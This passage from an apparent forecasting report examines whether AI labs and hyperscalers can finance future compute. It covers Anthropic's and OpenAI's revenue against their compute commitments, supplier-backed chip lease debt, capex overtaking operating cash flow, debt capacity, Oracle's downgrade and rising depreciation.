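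Much of the remaining compute may not be for sale. Five-year cloud contracts are common, and they protect the capacity a lab has already rented but also keep other customers' capacity off the market. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of them use it profitably themselves. Meta credits its recommender systems with much of the growth in an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so a lab would have to pay a great deal for the chips that run them.

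The cause of a capex cut matters at least as much as its size. If lenders pulled back while customers kept buying AI products, OpenAI and Anthropic could use their revenue to outbid weaker competitors for compute. If companies cut capex because customers were buying less AI, the labs' revenue would be falling too. The labs could briefly move idle inference chips to research, but they would still owe rent on them.

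Labs also rely on other companies to build data centers for them. About 470,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 were in the Indiana campus, which Amazon built largely for Anthropic. If Amazon had cancelled the campus, Anthropic would have had to find 40% of its compute elsewhere. Cuts to Amazon's warehouses or Meta's recommender systems would harm frontier training much less, so a forecaster needs to know which projects a company would cancel first.

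Strong customer demand can also limit the compute available for research. Suppose a lab divides its compute evenly between R&D and inference, and a capex cut limits growth in its total compute to 50% in a year when customers want twice as much inference. Serving them all would take two-thirds of the new total and leave R&D with the same amount as before. The lab could expand R&D by turning customers away, but it would then have less revenue to bid for chips the following year.

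## Can the AI labs pay for the compute they are ordering?

Both leading labs ran short of compute in 2026 and had to turn some users away. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up chips, and Anthropic began metering use during weekday peak hours, according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026). Both have since planned or ordered far more compute than their current revenue could pay for. Anthropic's finances are easier to check, because it published a prospectus in October before listing its shares and updated it in November.

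### Revenue beside compute bills

You and Bye put the two labs' combined run rate at $105 billion in August 2026. By the end of September, it was around $120 billion. Anthropic put its run rate at $71 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was approaching $50 billion, according to investor documents reported by the Financial Times and cited in Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026). Earlier press reports had put OpenAI's about $20 billion higher, which Blake attributes to a difference in method, not falling sales.

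The labs also count revenue differently. When a customer buys model access through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only the share that the cloud company passes on. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing together took 19% of Anthropic's revenue, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's method would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by at most 19%. Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion would still be at least $66 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's.

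Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed during 2026. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from about 145% to 47%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its coding agent and other products is nearing saturation. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' and expects growth to pick up. A chip shortage may also have limited growth, since Anthropic says customers want more than it can serve.

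October's figures favor the milder explanations. The run rate rose by $10 billion that month, which would be almost fivefold growth if it continued for a year, and the third quarter's 47% growth compounds to about the same annual rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis also gives reason for caution about apparent slowdowns. It found weak evidence that Anthropic's annual growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold after July 2025, but the company's run rate then grew about sevenfold in just the first seven months of 2026.

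Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. That is about $14 billion more than the revenue it expected for the year.

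Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute bill. Compute and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. That loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without the charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

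Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion, far more than the compute cost of serving customers, but it is unclear whether revenue from existing customers will also cover research and the next round of hardware.

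| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of September 2026 | $71 billion | Nearly $50 billion |
| Current compute spending | About $40 billion a year (third-quarter rate) | About $50 billion (2026 commitment) |
| Growth in compute spending | Fourfold a year | Threefold a year |
| Future compute | $901 billion in commitments, about half due by the end of 2030 | $856 billion planned for 2026–2030 |
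| Revenue forecast | $190–200 billion in 2028 | $350 billion in 2030 |

### What the labs have promised to spend

Anthropic's filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Some payments extend to 2045. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

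Anthropic's compute commitments total more than ten times its run rate, but when the payments are due matters more. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and costs other than compute kept taking about 34% of it, as they did in the third quarter excluding the donation charge, Anthropic would have $54 billion a year for compute. That is $17 billion less than it owes for the year to September 2027. Its commitments then average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, which would raise the yearly shortfall to $63 billion. The shortfalls would add up to roughly $220 billion by then.

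Anthropic could just about cover that. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its November share sales brought in more than $100 billion. It would then enter 2031 with very little money and about $449 billion of commitments still to pay. It would also have bought nothing beyond what it had already ordered, so its compute would grow much more slowly than the recent trend.

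Revenue could also fall. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay by use can cut back within weeks. These customers also account for much of Anthropic's rapid growth. Those covered by its retention measure spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier.

If its other costs stay at 34% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $177 billion a year in revenue to pay for $117 billion a year of compute. That is a little over twice its October run rate and somewhat below the $190 billion to $200 billion it forecasts for 2028. This is a fairly modest requirement for a company that has been growing several-fold a year, but that revenue would leave nothing for the additional compute Anthropic would need to keep up with its rivals.

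OpenAI's plan depends much more on investors. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, OpenAI expects to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, slightly more than its expected revenue of $840 billion. Other costs of $262 billion bring the cash burn, or negative free cash flow, to $278 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and is on track to exhaust it by 2028, so the plan requires roughly another $150 billion. Anthropic raised two-thirds of that amount in a single month. At the $1.2 trillion valuation OpenAI has discussed with investors, raising $150 billion would mean selling about an eighth of the company.

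OpenAI would need much more funding if its revenue grew more slowly than planned. It expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, an average of 77% a year. If revenue grew 50% a year instead, the total over the five years would be $475 billion rather than $840 billion. With unchanged spending, its cash burn would rise from $278 billion to about $640 billion. OpenAI would have to sell more than 40% of itself at the $1.2 trillion valuation, and investors would presumably pay less for a company so far behind its plan.

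OpenAI would probably cut its spending before that, because much of the $856 billion is a plan that it can revise. In February, it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The target rose by more than 40% in five months and could fall as quickly if revenue disappointed, except where OpenAI has signed binding contracts.

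### Ordering on a forecast

Labs have to order compute well before they know what they will earn. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a new data center takes about two years to build. A small error in the expected rate of revenue growth compounds over that time.

Take a lab with $50 billion of revenue that expects to triple it every year. It forecasts $450 billion in two years and orders compute worth 60% of that, or $270 billion a year. Revenue then only doubles each year and reaches $200 billion. The compute bill is $70 billion more than the lab's entire revenue, before it has paid a single employee. The same mistake does less damage over a shorter period:

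| Ordered ahead by | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | Compute bill | Bill as share of actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $150 billion | $100 billion | $90 billion | 90% |
| 18 months | $260 billion | $141 billion | $156 billion | 110% |
| 24 months | $450 billion | $200 billion | $270 billion | 135% |

In general, the bill as a share of revenue is:

planned share × (expected growth ÷ actual growth)^years

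With two years' lead time, revenue has to grow at least 2.3-fold a year to match the compute bill. A wide planned margin helps protect a lab against this error. If the lab had planned to spend only 40% of revenue on compute, the bill would rise to 90% of revenue, which its revenue would still cover.

The lab can also order too little. If it books $120 billion of compute, expecting demand to double, and demand triples instead, it has to turn customers away or rent more at short notice, usually at a higher price. It loses sales and perhaps market share, but it can still pay its bills. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended caution on these grounds, saying, in Tech Brew's paraphrase, that losing customers in the short term is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand.

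Amodei has criticized competitors for taking the opposite risk. At the New York Times' DealBook conference in December 2025, he said that some players were "YOLO-ing" (betting recklessly) and that they "pull the risk dial too far." On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast two months later, he said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players." Both remarks appear in taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, which argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and will probably suffer as a result.

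Anthropic did underestimate demand. It had projected growth of fourfold or less for 2026, according to Epoch AI, but by October its run rate was nine times what it had been at the start of the year. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Hindustan Times, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. That would be about half the quarter's compute bill, and it helps explain why compute rose as a share of revenue. Still, the financial damage was a weak quarter, whereas the lab in the example above would need $70 billion from investors just to cover its compute. Anthropic may have lost more from customers going to OpenAI, but that loss is much harder to measure.

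Anthropic has become less cautious since Amodei made those remarks. Its purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion in September 2026. The prospectus warns that margins may shrink as hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. It also describes compute as the limit on growth. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic will lose sales it was counting on if data centers open late, and will pay for idle chips if they open on time but customers don't come.

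How badly an error would hurt depends on whether Anthropic can get out of its contracts. Tom's Hardware compiled the terms from the October prospectus, and these are the five largest deals with stated amounts:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
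| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. SpaceXAI accounts for about $37 billion of that, so Anthropic could drop over a third of the yearly cost with three months' notice. This makes Anthropic's position safer than the total suggests, but it weakens SpaceX's, because the quick payback that Azhar calculated depends on Anthropic staying when it will soon be free to leave. However, SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, and might do so if another lab offered more for the chips.

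The contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel also delay the effect of weak revenue on compute. If its revenue fell short in 2027, it would still receive and owe money for the chips it ordered in 2026. It would cut new orders first, mostly for capacity due in late 2028 and after. Unless a lab came close to default, a forecaster would therefore see the revenue shortfall at least a year before compute growth slowed.

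### How outsiders pay for the chips

When a lab rents chips, their owner can borrow the money to buy them against the rent the lab has promised to pay. Epoch AI's August case study describes this arrangement for more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which Anthropic will use.

Anthropic agreed to lease the racks of chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a separate company set up for the purpose. AI XPV Platform borrows $34.5 billion to buy the racks and repays the loans with Anthropic's rent. The lenders are investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the racks that secure it. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

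The debt comes in three tranches, which are groups of loans with different protections:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom's backstop would let it take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom would then pay what the A1 and A2 lenders were still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Even with all $30 billion of those loans outstanding, the lenders would lose principal only if the racks brought in less than $1 billion or Broadcom failed to pay, so they are relying mainly on Broadcom's credit.

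Broadcom's support is worth at most 2.75 percentage points to lenders, the difference between the A2 and B rates, because part of that difference reflects A2 lenders' right to be repaid first. If Anthropic repaid the $24 billion in equal yearly installments over five years, an interest rate of 8.5% instead of 5.75% would raise each payment by about 8%. That is a fairly small cost for Anthropic and is unlikely to stop such a deal. It is harder to tell whether investors would supply $30 billion at any reasonable rate without the backstop, because they supplied only $4.5 billion that way in this deal.

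The buildings have separate financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They will rent the data centers to the cloud company Fluidstack, which will rent the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest at one site, Lake Mariner, which Epoch AI attributes to possible construction delays and the conditions and limits on Google's promise.

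Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute soon, but this depends on established suppliers being willing to carry part of the risk. Anthropic's November share sale is better evidence for that conclusion than the loans are, because nobody guarantees shareholders against losses. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and enlarged the offering by about 19%, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

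But one successful sale, by the fastest-growing lab, is weak evidence of how much investors would provide each year. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, want to use the loan structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, the chips would cost close to $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of the debt, its maximum exposure would be about $580 billion, twenty times what it has promised so far. The exposure would fall as the labs paid rent, but lenders would need to be confident that Broadcom could pay even a fraction of that sum.

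### Guarantors who are also sellers

The main objection to supplier-backed lending is that it moves the risk to companies that profit from the sale. Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, has an interest in making the loan possible because it might sell fewer chips without it. It earns the profit soon after delivery, while any loss on its guarantee comes years later. The lenders it protects have less reason to examine whether Anthropic can pay. Only the B lenders, with 13% of the debt, depend mainly on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips for repayment.

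Broadcom still takes on financial risk by making the guarantee, and it probably knows more than most lenders about demand for AI chips. Its willingness to take that risk is some evidence that the business is sound, but the evidence is weaker because Broadcom is also exposed to Anthropic in many other ways. Besides the leases and the backstop, Broadcom bought shares in November's private placement, and Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to it, NDTV Profit reports. Google sells Anthropic computing power, guarantees rent on its data centers and owns a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

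These exposures would all cause losses at the same time. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would lose one of its largest customers and much of the value of its stake in Anthropic. It might also have to pay Fluidstack's rent. Broadcom would have to find a new tenant for the racks or sell them, most likely while other labs were also cutting their orders. That would reduce what it could recover from the racks just when it had to pay out on its guarantee. Lenders who treat Broadcom's credit as independent of Anthropic's are therefore taking more risk than the interest rate suggests.

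Circular financing, such as Google's investment in a customer that rents its chips, is also a concern because the money that returns to the investor as revenue makes demand for its products look stronger than outside customers would support. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC were among the buyers in the $26 billion private placement, and each makes or sells equipment that Anthropic buys or rents.

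For Anthropic, the circular part is fairly small. The placement was about a quarter of the $107 billion deal, and other investors bought the rest. The placement would cover less than five months of the compute payments due in the coming year, while customers pay Anthropic more than three times the placement's value each year. Supplier money matters more to a lab like OpenAI, whose revenue does not cover its compute.

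Broadcom and its partners intend their lending platform for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a default by one lab could raise the other's costs. Lenders would reassess all of Broadcom's promises, and Broadcom might stop making new ones. A forecast that assumes one lab will keep growing if the other runs into financial trouble would then be too optimistic about total frontier compute.

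## How much unprofitable spending can the hyperscalers carry?

Google can guarantee rent on Anthropic's data centers because its older businesses bring in so much cash. The hyperscalers' ability to buy chips ahead of AI revenue also depends on cash from their older businesses, plus whatever they can raise from outside. Cash from operations comes in every year, however much a company spent the year before. But lenders accept only so much debt relative to earnings, so each year a company borrows to cover a shortfall leaves it less room to borrow later.

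The companies have only recently started to use that borrowing capacity. FactSet (2026), a financial-data company, calculates that new debt equaled 9% of the five hyperscalers' capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026.

### Capex has overtaken operating cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five companies' combined capex was growing about 70% a year and their combined operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each total, using data from the second quarter of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Its capex figures included only cash payments for property and equipment. They left out new finance leases, which commit a company to years of payments.

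The crossing date depends somewhat on the method. Starting the cash-flow curve at different points in 2022 and 2023 puts the date anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

Third-quarter results provide a check on the projection. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and Meta's come from the company itself. Microsoft's free cash flow comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and its cash capex comes from Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). Oracle's figures, which cover its June-to-August quarter, come from CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*.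 Amazon (2026) highlights operating cash flow for the past twelve months, $168.3 billion, so the table uses a quarter of that.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $42 billion | $78.7 billion | About −$37 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
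| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Oracle | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion | Already crossed |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | About $198 billion | $233 billion | About −$35 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

The five companies' combined capital spending therefore exceeded their operating cash flow by a wide margin. The estimate for Amazon is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The other four companies together had free cash flow of about $2 billion. For all five to break even, Amazon would have needed $77 billion of operating cash flow in a single quarter, outside the holiday season. That is nearly half its total for the year.

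Alphabet's capex overtook its operating cash flow in the second quarter, about three quarters ahead of trend, and Meta's did so a year ahead. Both shortfalls are a little less dramatic than they look. Meta's capex figure includes repayments on finance leases, which Epoch AI excludes and which may account for part of its small shortfall. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier even though its operating income rose 30%, mainly because more cash was tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items. By Rijo's calculation, these items lowered its cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with the same quarter of 2025. Without that change, Alphabet would have had free cash flow of about $12 billion, but the five companies together would still have been about $13 billion short.

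Other one-off factors also improved the total. Microsoft's capex, including finance leases, was about $5 billion below its forecast, which the company attributed to other firms delivering capacity late. Oracle's customers paid in advance for $11.4 billion of its capex, which probably explains much of the jump in its operating cash flow.

Capex has also been growing faster than Epoch AI's 70%. It rose 114% from a year earlier at Alphabet and 103% at Microsoft. Amazon's net purchases of property and equipment rose about 82% over twelve months. Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

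### The shortfall on the same trends

Multiplying the third-quarter totals by four gives capex of about $930 billion a year and operating cash flow of about $790 billion. If both kept growing at Epoch AI's rates, the yearly shortfall after t years would be:

shortfall = $930 billion × 1.7^t − $790 billion × 1.23^t

Capex would exceed operating cash flow by about $610 billion a year in the third quarter of 2027 and $1.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2028, up from $140 billion now. A single quarter is a noisy starting point, and Alphabet's inventory makes this one look worse than usual. But even if capex and operating cash flow had both started at exactly $800 billion, the same growth rates would produce a shortfall of about $380 billion after one year and $1.1 trillion after two.

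Operating cash flow would have to double in a year to keep up with 70% growth in capex from here. Capex growth is more likely to slow. Analysts' forecasts reported by Fortune imply a shortfall of only around $200 billion in 2027. But analysts have underestimated capex before. According to The Next Web, their consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

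### How much more the companies can borrow

Lenders and rating agencies commonly compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, which is yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. (Amortization spreads the cost of intangible assets over time, as depreciation does for physical ones.) The room for more debt is:

debt capacity = tolerated ratio × EBITDA − existing net debt

Net debt, which is debt minus cash, rises by a dollar whether a company spends a dollar of its reserves or a dollar it has borrowed. FactSet puts the typical downgrade threshold for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at net debt of 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA. The estimate below excludes Oracle, which is already far more indebted and has little room left.

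The inputs are approximate:

- **EBITDA: $700 billion a year.** The four companies' operating income was running at about $550 billion a year in the third quarter, without Meta's $9.9 billion legal charge. EBITDA is higher because it adds back depreciation. Their operating cash flow, about $700 billion a year, is a reasonable stand-in.
- **Debt: $730 billion.** FactSet estimates about $700 billion for all five companies in mid-2026, and Alphabet issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. Part of the total belongs to Oracle, so counting it all against the other four is cautious.
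- **Cash: $330 billion.** This assumes that the other three companies each have about as much as Meta's $82 billion.

Net debt is then $400 billion, or about 0.6 times EBITDA, which fits FactSet's description of the four hyperscalers as being well below the thresholds. They could add $300 billion of net debt before reaching 1.0 times EBITDA and $650 billion before reaching 1.5 times. If Epoch AI's trends continue, their combined shortfall would be about $300 billion over the first year and $880 billion over the second.

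The capacity also rises as earnings grow, so the table assumes that EBITDA grows as fast as operating cash flow. It includes a limit of 2.5 times EBITDA, at which the companies would presumably have lost their current ratings.

| Net debt limit | Capex grows 70%, cash flow 23% | Capex slows to 40%, cash flow 23% | Capex grows 70%, cash flow speeds up to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 times EBITDA | 1.5 years | 2 years | 2 years |
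| 1.5 times EBITDA | 2 years | 3.5 years | 3 years |
| 2.5 times EBITDA | 3 years | 5 years | 4.5 years |

On current trends, the four companies could cover the shortfall until roughly late 2028 without exceeding 1.5 times EBITDA. Raising the limit to 2.5 times adds only about one year, because the shortfall compounds. Slowing capex growth to 40% a year would help more, keeping the companies within 1.5 times EBITDA until early 2030. Their compute purchases would still grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 a year, depending on how fast chips improve.

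The table leaves out interest on the new debt, dividends and share buybacks, so the companies would reach the limit somewhat sooner unless they also sold shares. It also combines companies that do not share their money. Microsoft has a surplus, while Amazon's shortfall alone is bigger than the five-company total. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June and minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. On these trends, Amazon would reach its limit well before the group, and Microsoft well after.

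### Leases and other commitments

Hyperscalers also sign long leases on data centers that outside owners build, usually with money from private lenders. Leasing lowers capex and makes free cash flow look better, but the hyperscaler still owes the rent.

FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease commitments that do not yet appear as debt on the five companies' balance sheets. Oracle has roughly $270 billion of these, almost three times its planned capex for the current fiscal year, which leaves about $550 billion for the other four. Adding that $550 billion to the four companies' $400 billion of net debt would bring the total to almost 1.4 times their EBITDA. That would put them over the lower threshold, with only about $100 billion of room below the upper one.

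Counting the leases in full is too harsh, because many of the payments are a decade or more away and the data centers should earn something in the meantime. But a lender has to assume that the rent will come due whether or not AI customers appear, so leaving the leases out is too generous. If the limit is 1.5 times, the true capacity today is probably between $100 billion and $650 billion.

Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Much of this probably pays for future purchases that the capex trend already includes, so subtracting the whole amount from debt capacity would count those purchases twice. The commitments mainly make it harder for Alphabet to cut capex quickly if lenders become nervous.

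### Bonds, shares and buybacks in 2026

So far, investors have supplied the money. Amazon recently sold $25 billion of bonds and received orders for 2.5 times that amount, although a sale in March drew orders for 3.2 times the amount offered. Alphabet's $84.75 billion share sale in June was the largest equity deal ever by an already listed company. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion is a program of gradual sales, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards. This program still helps pay for data centers, because Alphabet would otherwise have used its own cash for those taxes. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter.

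Meta wants to raise about $95 billion in a similar way, partly by selling a new class of non-voting shares. Selling these won't weaken Mark Zuckerberg's control, which removes one reason a founder might stop issuing stock. If Alphabet and Meta completed all their planned sales, they would raise about $180 billion, roughly 60% of the four companies' first-year shortfall on current trends but only a fifth of the second year's.

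Companies have also cut what they return to shareholders. Alphabet bought back no stock in the third quarter, and Meta's statement of capital returns for the quarter lists only $1.4 billion of dividends. The others have little left to cut, but Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reports $10.2 billion of dividends and buybacks, so Microsoft could free up about $40 billion a year by ending both.

Investors are becoming more wary. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it reported third-quarter results, although its cloud division had grown at its fastest rate in nearly five years. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributes the fall partly to worry about Amazon's cash burn. Alphabet's shares fell 8% after hours on the day of its results. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default has reached a record, while Microsoft's remains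 the lowest among the largest technology companies. Investors are therefore already distinguishing between companies that can pay for their data centers from operations and those that need outside money. When its share price falls, a company also has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

### A company near its limit

Oracle is the best available example of what happens when borrowing becomes difficult. Its capex rose from 47% of operating cash flow to 174% in four years. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, because of the company's rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Moody's rates Oracle one notch higher but has warned that it may also cut its rating. Some funds cannot hold debt below investment grade, so one more cut by S&P could considerably shrink Oracle's pool of lenders.

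Oracle (2026) sold $20 billion of new shares in the quarter after its fiscal year ended in May, and its interest expense was 55% higher than a year earlier. 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's September earnings call, reports that the company will limit its own cash capex to $70 billion this fiscal year, with customers covering the rest of a $90 billion to $95 billion total. In October, Oracle promised to raise no more than another $20 billion for AI through fiscal 2030, which is less than a third of that $70 billion limit. It also said that its capex would peak this fiscal year and next.

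Oracle has therefore kept growing by shifting costs to its customers. It signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter, and customers will pay in advance or bring their own chips for most of them. It also delivered 850 megawatts of computing capacity, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, including chips it had ordered before the downgrade. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. Frontier compute data alone would not have revealed Oracle's financial trouble.

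Customer prepayment can work for the industry only while the customers have money. When OpenAI pays Oracle in advance, OpenAI's investors and suppliers carry the financing burden instead of Oracle's lenders. If several hyperscalers asked for prepayment at once, the labs would have to raise the money just after investors had become less willing to lend to the hyperscalers, which are much stronger companies.

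### Will AI revenue close the gap?

Epoch AI's projection assumes that operating cash flow keeps growing at its past rate, but the companies are spending this money to make cash flow grow faster. Their cloud businesses give some reason to expect that it will. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48%.

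Jassy expects Amazon's cloud division to grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. The division currently earns about $71 billion a year in operating income, and two years of 40% growth at the same profit margin would add about $68 billion a year. That would bring Amazon's operating cash flow from $168 billion to about $236 billion a year before tax, slightly more than the $220 billion of capex it plans for 2026. Adding back depreciation would raise the figure further.

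If Amazon held capex at this year's level, cloud growth could probably bring its free cash flow back above zero by 2028. If capex kept growing 70% a year, it would pass $600 billion in 2028, and the same cloud growth would cover less than half of it. The reply is therefore persuasive that the companies can afford to keep spending at today's level, but much less so that they can afford the growth that compute forecasts assume.

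Operating cash flow shows little sign of faster growth yet. It rose about 29% at both Amazon (over twelve months) and Microsoft (in the quarter), slightly above Epoch AI's 23%, but only 13% at Alphabet over the first nine months of the year. Part of the lag comes from construction, since a data center earns nothing until it opens. Oracle's finance chief says its projects turn nearly all their after-tax EBITDA into free cash flow once customers are using them. That sounds plausible once the building is finished and the chips are paid for, but it leaves out the cost of replacing the chips later.

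Future cloud revenue also depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, a concentration that FactSet lists as a risk across the whole group. At the end of September, Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned, almost the same as in June, and new commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier. Microsoft was therefore signing new contracts about as fast as it converted old ones into revenue, and Azure's fast growth cannot continue indefinitely if that persists. One quarter is too little to establish a slowdown.

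### What the profits leave out

Defenders of the spending often point out that all five companies are profitable. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the quarter when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Its capex was $51.4 billion, but it deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation in calculating its profit, mostly on assets bought in earlier years.

Depreciation will keep rising toward the level of capex even if capex stops rising. Suppose Alphabet keeps spending at its third-quarter rate of about $205 billion a year, with 65% going to servers and networking equipment that last six years and the rest to data centers that last 20. After six years, depreciation on these purchases would be about $155 billion a year. Alphabet's total depreciation is now about $33 billion a year, and its operating income is about $162 billion. Without additional revenue, the increase in depreciation would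 eliminate most of that income.

The profits still give lenders good reason to believe that the companies are in no immediate danger. But they are poor evidence that the AI spending is paying off, because most of its cost has not yet been deducted from them.

Depreciation will also reduce profit sooner as companies shift spending from buildings to chips. About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived assets, compared with half of it a year ago, according to 财联社's report on its results, *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Chips can start earning revenue soon after delivery, which helps cash flow. But FactSet notes that replacing old chips will eventually take up more of each year's capex, so companies will find it harder to cut spending without losing capacity they already rent to customers.

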